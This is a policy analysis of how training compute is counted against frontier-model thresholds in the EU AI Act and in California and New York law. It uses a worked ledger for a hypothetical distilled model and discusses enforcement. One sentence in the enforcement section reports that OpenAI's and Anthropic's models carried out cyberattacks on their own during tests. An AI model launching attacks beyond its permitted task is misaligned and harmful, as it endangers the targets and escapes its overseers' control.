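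SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, drops the cost condition from the definition and makes clear that fine-tuning counts. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The model with 9×10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 1.3×10^25 of fine-tuning therefore totals 1.03×10^26 FLOP and counts as a frontier model.

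The statute refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the compute used to train inherited weights counts, much as it does in the EU. But the duties fall only on a developer that itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company therefore isn't covered merely for lightly fine-tuning someone else's frontier model, whereas the EU test is whether the company used more than a third of the original compute.

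The order and both Californian texts count integer and floating-point operations. The EU counts only floating-point operations, so training in 8-bit integers would add nothing to an EU total. Nearly all large training runs use floating-point formats, so this difference hardly matters at present.

### The six EU categories under the American wording

Neither the executive order nor the Californian definitions mention any of the six kinds of compute on the Commission's list, so the American entries below are all inferences. In the last column, only the entry marked "stated" comes directly from Epoch AI.

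| Kind of compute | Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 | SB 53 | Epoch AI's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating public synthetic data | Probably out | Probably out | Out (stated for synthetic data in general) |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Out | Out | Probably out |
| Experiments that only teach the developers | Probably out | Probably out | Probably out |
| Training distillation parents | Probably out | Probably out, unless the student inherits weights | Probably out |
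| Training reward models and value functions | Unclear | Value functions probably in, reward models unclear | Probably out |
| Recomputing activations | In on a literal reading | In on a literal reading | Out if the estimate uses 6PD |

When an American law doesn't mention evaluations, it is reasonable to assume that their compute isn't counted, because testing a model doesn't train it. The same assumption works fairly well for experiments on separate, smaller models, which belong to other training runs.

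Read literally, the American texts include recomputation, because they count the operations used to train a model and chips carry out recomputed operations during training. Suppose a run takes 8×10^25 FLOP by the formula 6PD. With full recomputation, the chips execute 1.07×10^26, which is above the American threshold. A court might well reject the literal reading, since it would make a model's status depend on how much memory its developer's chips have. A developer in the EU can point to the exclusion for recomputation.

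SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which ordinarily includes training a value function alongside the main model. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3.3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, including a value function the same size as the model. The total under SB 53 is probably 1.03×10^26 FLOP. The Commission leaves out the value function, which removes a third of the reinforcement learning compute and lowers the total to 9.2×10^25. A reward model is easier to describe as a separate project because developers usually train it beforehand.

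The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but the American wording probably leaves it out, because generating a dataset is neither part of the original training run nor a modification of the model. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took a quarter as much compute as pre-training. At that ratio, a model with 8.5×10^25 FLOP of pre-training would have 1.06×10^26 by the EU's method but probably still 8.5×10^25 under SB 53.

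Logits are harder to classify. The parent model's forward passes look like part of the student's training compute if they run during that training, but if the developer computes the same logits a month earlier and stores them, they look more like a dataset. A distilled model could therefore fall above or below California's threshold depending on when its developer ran the parent, even though the arithmetic and the student would be identical.

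### Covering the student because of its parent

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This test depends only on whether the parent model is covered and how much the distilled model's compute cost, so nobody would have to add the two models' operations together.

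Suppose Model M learns from a parent with 400 billion parameters that was trained on 50 trillion tokens using 1.2×10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour and 40% of peak speed, training would cost about $170 million for the parent and about $9 million for Model M. New York's clause would cover both models, even though Model M's own training used only 6.3% of the threshold compute. If the parent contributed 1 trillion tokens of private text, Model M's total under EU rules would be 7.1×10^24 FLOP, and the provider would have no extra duties.

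Adding the parent's training compute would also bring Model M's total to 1.26×10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold. The two approaches differ more for small students. A model with 1 billion parameters that trained on 1 trillion tokens of the parent's text would have cost around $8,400. Adding the parent's compute would put its total above 10^26 FLOP too, making it a frontier model even if a university group had made it over a weekend. New York's minimum cost excludes such models.

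Adding the parent's compute to the student's covers some students that New York's clause does not. If the parent took 9.8×10^25 FLOP, the clause exempts both the parent and any student, but adding Model M's compute brings the total to 1.04×10^26, which is over the threshold. This is a weak argument for addition, because the student would have stricter duties than the larger model it learned from, while most likely being less capable.

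The New York clause also has weaknesses. It applies to students of a model above 10^26, so it seems not to cover a student of a student. It defines distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so a developer could avoid it by training a student of the same size or arguing that its student is clearly weaker. The $5 million minimum measures the size of the project, not how much the student learned from the parent.

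Even so, a threshold rule works better if it covers a student model whenever the parent model is covered. This avoids counting the same compute twice, and a customer renting the parent doesn't need to know its training FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that would have gone further. It covered models with enough compute to be expected to show "similar or greater performance" to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. A developer that reached that level with less compute might have disputed whether the words "quantity of computing power" covered its model, but the aim was to cover models based on what they could do. The drawback is that, before training, a developer can predict compute much more accurately than benchmark scores. The legislature dropped the performance test from the final bill.

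New York's clause on distillation may no longer be law, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53, which has no such clause. A developer with a distilled model would need to check the amended definition to know whether the clause applies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the think tank AEI, reports that New York, California and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the definitions in all three states now have practical consequences.

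### California's yearly review

California may soon fill some of the gaps. Section 22757.14 of its Business and Professions Code requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and to submit its first report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other criteria, whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

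These criteria favour a narrow count. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it will use, and an auditor can check both afterwards. Nobody knows in advance how many experiments will fail. The EU requires providers to count synthetic data they generated and threw away, but an outsider would find that amount very hard to verify. On these criteria alone, California would have good reason to exclude recomputation explicitly and little reason to copy the EU's rule on private synthetic data.

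The criteria are less detailed on research compute that has become important in its own right. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Newsom suggested requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This would deal with some of that research compute separately.

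A separate disclosure avoids the main difficulty with counting research compute, which is dividing it among models. Model M's developer could report that its AI agents used 6.6×10^24 FLOP in a year without deciding how much of that belonged to Model M. The regulator would learn that the company was automating a lot of its research, and Model M's total would stay the same. The developer would still have to decide which work counts as automating AI development, since the same agents may also fix bugs in its billing software.

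### Epoch AI's convention

Outsiders rarely see a developer's records, so they often rely on Epoch AI's database to guess which models are above a threshold. Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training compute, giving each FLOP the same weight, and leaves out "ancillary" uses such as synthetic data generation. This method is close to SB 53's definition and further from the EU's.

For an ordinary model, the two methods give nearly the same figure. But if Model M learns from the 400-billion-parameter parent's logits on all 15 trillion of its tokens, its EU total is 1.83×10^25 FLOP. Its total under Epoch AI's convention is probably 6.3×10^24 FLOP, since running the parent seems to be an ancillary use. Someone who looked up Model M in the database would conclude that it was well below the EU threshold, even though its EU total is almost twice that threshold.

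The difference in what counts as training compute also affects forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Using Epoch AI's data, Kumar and Manning estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They warn that these aren't counts of regulated models. For example, some models will never be available in the EU, and companies that modify a model may acquire duties too.

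Counting private synthetic data probably wouldn't change the overall number of models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP much. Kumar and Manning found that, in a given year, models ten times the size of others received roughly ten times as much compute in total, which implies about the same number of models in each tenfold range. About 28 models were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. If the range just below held as many, and counting private synthetic data raised every total by a quarter, about a tenth of the models in that range, or three, would cross the threshold. Even with a share as high as phi-4's, three more models would make little difference to a forecast that runs from 103 to 306.

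The database also misses some models. Kumar and Manning used entries that meet at least one test of notability, such as 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Epoch AI notes in its projections that undercounting gets worse as a threshold falls further behind the leading models, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented. By 2028, undercounting could easily affect the EU count more than any of the exclusions.

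One alternative that Kumar and Manning examine is a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. They expect it would add 14 to 16 models a year. This threshold would be much less sensitive to the counting convention. If a new rule raised all totals by a quarter, the largest run's total would rise by a quarter too, and the same models would be covered. The convention would still matter where only some developers rely on distillation or synthetic data. It would also be awkward for a company's duties to depend on a competitor's training run.

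### Anthropic's statement about its own models

Estimates of training compute can be wrong for reasons other than the counting convention. In December 2026 Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper that the European Commission cites for the formula 6PD.

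Outside estimates often start from a guess about hardware, and small changes in that guess change the estimate a lot. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, first estimated that the initial training run of the Claude Opus 4 models used 3×10^26 FLOP, equivalent to the work of about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. After the announcement, Nesov revised this to about 25,000 H100s, probably working in 16-bit arithmetic and at lower utilisation. Halving the number of chips halves the estimate, and moving from 8-bit to 16-bit halves it again because the chips perform half as many operations per second.

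*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong post under which Nesov was commenting, reports a clarification on social media that Anthropic's figure covers post-training and reinforcement learning. That matches SB 53's wording and Epoch AI's convention. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, run parent and reward models, or train value functions.

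There is some reason to think the figure left out at least synthetic data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's account of the announcement, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the figure as the compute for a single training run and lists experiments and synthetic data among Anthropic's other uses of compute. If a Claude model took 9×10^25 FLOP by that measure and its synthetic data took an additional fifth of that amount, an EU-style total would be 1.08×10^26 FLOP.

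Distillation could make a bigger difference. Nesov speculates from published loss curves that the 2026 model Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If a model trained with less than 10^26 operations did learn from one trained with more, the teacher's training compute wouldn't be included in the student's figure under SB 53, in Epoch AI's database or in the EU.

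Because the announcement uses the word "most", it is consistent, as Nesov points out, with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The company may therefore have frontier models in California's sense, though several of its best-known models may fall outside the definition. The announcement probably changes nothing in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower.

Kaplan attributes recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, the threshold itself will matter more in America than disputes over which operations to count. Anthropic has been calling since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

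If American lawmakers lowered their threshold to 10^25 FLOP without defining what counts, they would face the same borderline cases as the EU without its rules for deciding them. For example, a training run of 8×10^24 FLOP, plus full recomputation, would fall below the threshold in the EU but, on a literal reading of the American wording, above it in California.

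## Adding up the total and separating excluded compute in practice

To compare Model M with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its provider has to sort everything that ran on its chips into counted and excluded compute, then add up the counted part. The sorting is harder than the addition because chip usage records don't separate the two kinds of work.

### The full ledger for Model M

The table uses the amounts from the earlier examples. It assumes that a parent with 400 billion parameters generated 1 trillion tokens of private text for Model M, and that Model M then went through reinforcement learning on 2×10^11 tokens, with a value function.

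| Compute | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the private text | 8×10^23 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, without the value function | 1.68×10^23 | Yes, if running the auxiliary models counts |
| Counted total | 7.3×10^24 | |
| Training the parent | 4.8×10^25 | No |
| Experiments | 1.26×10^25 | No |
| Recomputing activations throughout pre-training | 2.1×10^24 | No |
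| Training the value function | 8.4×10^22 | No |
| Evaluations | 1.4×10^22 | No |
| Training the reward model | 8.4×10^20 | No |
| Excluded total | 6.3×10^25 | |

Model M stays below the threshold, so its provider has no extra duties. But the excluded compute is nearly nine times the counted compute, and including a twentieth of it would put Model M over the threshold.

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. In this ledger, pre-training makes up 87% of the counted compute but 9% of the counted and excluded compute together.

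The parent model and the experiments account for 96% of the excluded compute, and both amounts are assumptions. A developer that copied other companies' published methods might run far fewer experiments, but its counted total would stay the same.

| Change to the ledger | Counted total |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the synthetic text | 6.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Running the reward and reference models doesn't count | 7.2×10^24 FLOP |
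| The parent provides logits for all 15 trillion tokens instead of text | 1.85×10^25 FLOP |
| The same, but the parent uses only 40 billion parameters per token | 7.7×10^24 FLOP |
| Model M starts from older weights that took 4×10^24 FLOP to train | 1.13×10^25 FLOP |
| Seven discarded post-training versions count, at 5×10^23 FLOP each | 1.08×10^25 FLOP |
| A quarter of the experiments count because no human learned from them | 1.04×10^25 FLOP |

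The total depends most on what the developer takes from the parent model. The totals in the last two rows cross the threshold only on disputed readings of the exclusion for lessons learnt by humans. The dispute over compute for running auxiliary models hardly affects Model M, because that compute is less than 1% of the total, but it would matter for a model trained with trillions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

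### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission describes two estimation methods and lets providers choose whichever suits the work they are estimating, so a provider can use one for pre-training and the other for reinforcement learning.

The architecture-based method calculates each stage's compute from the model's design and the amount of data, as 6PD does for pre-training. The provider leaves out excluded compute by not entering it, but could also forget to enter compute that counts. If Model M's provider entered only the pre-training run, it would miss 13% of the counted compute, and the calculation would not show that anything was missing.

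The formula 6PD is fairly accurate for a single run. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP with 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes the comparisons between tokens. The gap is about 6%, even though roughly 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

The annex gives no formula for generating synthetic data, which takes only forward passes. A provider that applied 6PD to the parent's 1 trillion tokens would get 2.4×10^24 FLOP, three times the right amount.

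The hardware-based method instead calculates compute from hardware records, using the formula C = N × L × H × U. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 H100 chip-hours, which comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

This method starts from everything the chips did, so the provider has to subtract the excluded work, apart from recomputation where the measure of utilisation already leaves it out. Suppose everything in the ledger except the parent's training ran on one cluster. The chips did 2.2×10^25 FLOP, about as much as 1,800 H100s would in a year at 40% of peak speed. The provider has to subtract 1.48×10^25 to get 7.3×10^24, so a 10% error in the amount subtracted changes the result by 20%. If the parent had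 trained on the same cluster too, the same 10% error would change the result by 86%.

Adding up the items that count is much safer than starting with the whole cluster's compute and subtracting what is excluded. Hardware records work best when the provider applies them to one counted stage at a time.

### Why exclusions are hard to apply to hardware logs

Erben and colleagues still prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method, and reveals little about a model's design. But they warn that no one can tell from hardware logs which technique used which operations. Utilisation records cover a whole chip, and engineers currently can't measure each process's utilisation separately when two share the chip.

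To separate counted work from excluded work, a provider might have to run them on different hardware, which could slow training because the machines would have to exchange more data. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that a definition of cumulative compute avoid excluding specific techniques. That recommendation fits poorly with their own rules, which leave out reusable synthetic data and discarded branches. It fits even less well with the Commission's six exclusions, which in effect push providers toward the architecture-based method.

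The warning is most serious for work inside a training step. Training a parent, a reward model or a small experimental model is normally a separate job with its own start and end times, as are most evaluations, so a provider can leave out the whole job. The value function and recomputation share chips with counted work, so the provider can't separate them using job logs, but it can calculate the compute each one uses from the numbers of parameters and tokens. For the value function, it would subtract a third of Model M's reinforcement learning compute.

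Number formats can cause a larger error. If a reward model runs in 8 bits on the same chips that train Model M in 16 bits, Erben and colleagues would use the 8-bit peak speed for both, although it is twice the 16-bit speed. They accept that this may overstate the compute, and the estimate could be up to twice the true figure. Model M's reinforcement learning uses so little compute that doubling its estimate would not put the model over the threshold, but the same error in pre-training would.

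Job logs alone are also not enough to classify the work. A job that the developer labelled "experiment" in March may have produced text that Model M trained on in June. To defend excluding the job's compute, the provider needs a record of both how long the job ran and what happened to its output.

### What the error margins allow

The three percentage allowances in the guidance on counting compute apply to different things. The Commission's 30% is for uncertainty in the overall estimate, the JRC study's 20% is for minor techniques, and the 5% in the Frontier Model Forum's brief is for simplifications in the calculation, such as ignoring layer normalisation (a small step that keeps activations within a steady range).

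For Model M, 30% of the counted total is 2.2×10^24 FLOP, 20% is 1.5×10^24 and 5% is 3.6×10^23. Under the 20% rule, the provider wouldn't have to track the synthetic data or the reinforcement learning in detail, since together they make up 13% of the total. The Commission has no such rule, so the provider still has to estimate both.

The two estimation methods can disagree by more than the Commission's margin. At the JRC study's average gap, a factor of 1.4, a provider that reports the lower figure when the higher one is right exceeds the margin, with an error of 40% of the reported estimate. If it reports the higher figure and the lower one is right, the error is 29%, just within the margin. The geometric mean of the two would be at most 18% off. Individual models vary widely around the average gap, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a provider near the threshold can have little confidence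 in an estimate from one method alone.

With a 30% margin, a reported total of 7.3×10^24 FLOP could mean that actual compute was as high as 9.5×10^24. That is still below the threshold, but the range for any estimate above 7.7×10^24 extends past it. The Commission doesn't say what a provider should do in that case. Read literally, the guidelines call for the provider's best judgement, so an honest estimate of 9×10^24 keeps the model below the threshold. The provider would still be wise to measure more carefully, because the legal test is the compute actually used.

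The same margin roughly indicates which exclusions are worth separating. In the next table, the provider leaves one kind of excluded compute in Model M's total. The last column gives the excess as a share of the figure the provider would then report.

| Excluded compute left in | Reported total | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 5.5×10^25 FLOP | 87% |
| Experiments | 2.0×10^25 FLOP | 63% |
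| Recomputation | 9.4×10^24 FLOP | 22% |
| Value function | 7.4×10^24 FLOP | 1.1% |
| Evaluations | 7.3×10^24 FLOP | 0.2% |
| Reward model | 7.3×10^24 FLOP | 0.01% |

The last four together come to 23%, which is within the margin. Including them would bring Model M to 9.5×10^24, still under the threshold. The exclusions are optional, so the provider may count all four. Separating the three smallest is hardly worth a few hours of an engineer's time. Recomputation is worth separating because counting it would use up three-quarters of the room Model M has left under the threshold. The parent and the experiments are far outside the margin, so the provider needs good evidence that it classified them correctly, but a rough figure for their size is enough.

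### Records a provider needs

The European Commission expects providers to document how they estimated compute, what they assumed and how uncertain the estimate is. Erben and colleagues point out that the technical documentation the Act requires, even for models below the threshold, must also include the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and that the AI Office can ask to see it. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, so if Model M were one of them, its provider might never have to show anyone how it arrived at 7.3×10^24.

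The JRC study lists the basic records: the chips allocated to each training phase, their utilisation, the training time, the model's architecture and the method of calculation. Ideally, the provider would also write down a formula for each phase and link it to the underlying data. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs for each chip.

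Those records support the counted lines. The exclusions require different evidence, which follows from the conditions attached to each one:

- For public synthetic data, where and when the developer published it.
- For evaluations and red-teaming, proof that the transcripts never entered the training data.
- For experiments, what happened to the resulting weights and data, and who drew the lessons from them.
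- For a parent, how many tokens it processed for the student, and whether the student inherited any weights.
- For auxiliary models, separate figures for training them and running them.
- For recomputation, the training software's settings and the definition of utilisation used.

A provider has to keep two versions of this ledger, one forecasting compute and one recording what was used. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers of models expected to exceed the threshold notify the Commission once they have allocated the compute, then update the information when training ends and when the model is final. For a model like Model M, the updates matter more than the forecast, because its developer could decide after pre-training on a much longer reinforcement learning run than it had forecast.

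Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report, but the Commission's guidelines don't require a provider to list the compute it left out. The AI Office could therefore receive the figure of 7.3×10^24 without learning about a parent model that took 4.8×10^25. With an itemised report, the office might ask whether Model M has the capabilities of a larger model and should be designated as one with systemic risk. Itemising would add only modest work, because the excluded lines can be rough estimates. Companies may object that it reveals their research budgets and methods, though the Commission must keep commercial secrets confidential.

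### What an outside checker could verify

The AI Office can ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them, but this catches only large errors. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, while estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two. A provider that used 1.2×10^25 FLOP and reported 8×10^24 would be wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is within the normal disagreement. The comparison also relies on the provider's own figures, so it can't detect false figures that are consistent across both estimates.

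An inspector with the model's weights can count its parameters but can't tell from them how many tokens it trained on, let alone how many samples the developer threw away.

Electricity use could provide an independent estimate of how long the chips ran, but that check may be slow to develop. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed further rules on energy reporting among the matters to set aside in 2026.

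Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which gives an upper limit on a training run's compute. Erben and colleagues see two obstacles to relying on this information, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and a developer could divide its work among several cloud companies. The exclusions are also hard to check, because from the outside, training a parent model looks much like training the model that the developer will sell. Cloud records could show that a company used 7×10^25 FLOP without showing that only a tenth of it counts.

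Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would flag distilled models in particular, since distillation produces a better student model for the same counted compute. The provider of a flagged model might have lied about its compute, or it might have excluded the parent model's compute as the Commission intended. The check is still useful because either explanation might be a reason to examine the model.

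Employees are probably the most likely source of evidence about a misclassified compute job. The AI Office now has a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, including engineers and contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where they can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, but they rarely see the training logs.

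### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The July amendments to the AI Act didn't delay these powers. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the amendments also let the AI Office carry out inspections, but describes this power alongside the office's new responsibility for AI systems built on general-purpose models, so it is doubtful whether an inspector could use it to examine a model's training logs.

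There is no public sign so far that the AI Office has checked anyone's compute count. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. According to Mondaq, the security questions also covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* links the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with cyberattacks that their models carried out on their own during tests.

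Compute may still have affected which providers received additional questions. Mätzler reports that these went to providers of models with systemic risk, so the AI Office must already have some way of identifying those models. Mätzler also infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have checked the criteria for systemic risk and drafted their documentation. A provider that has never drawn up a ledger would have trouble showing that it had checked the criteria.

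According to Mondaq, each request to a model provider must include a warning about fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that left out an item based on a debatable reading of the guidelines would therefore be wise to say so in its answer, instead of giving only the total.

The Commission seems more interested in testing what models can do. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements alone. Direct tests would make the compute count less important for the best-known models, which the AI Office will examine anyway. They would reduce its importance less for a model like Model M, because someone first has to select that model for testing.

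Such models are unlikely to be a priority. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Even Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants the Commission to use its powers early, suggested concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models.

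The threshold itself may also change. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis, reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP. Model M would then be below the threshold even if the Commission abolished all six exclusions, because the whole ledger adds up to 7×10^25 FLOP.
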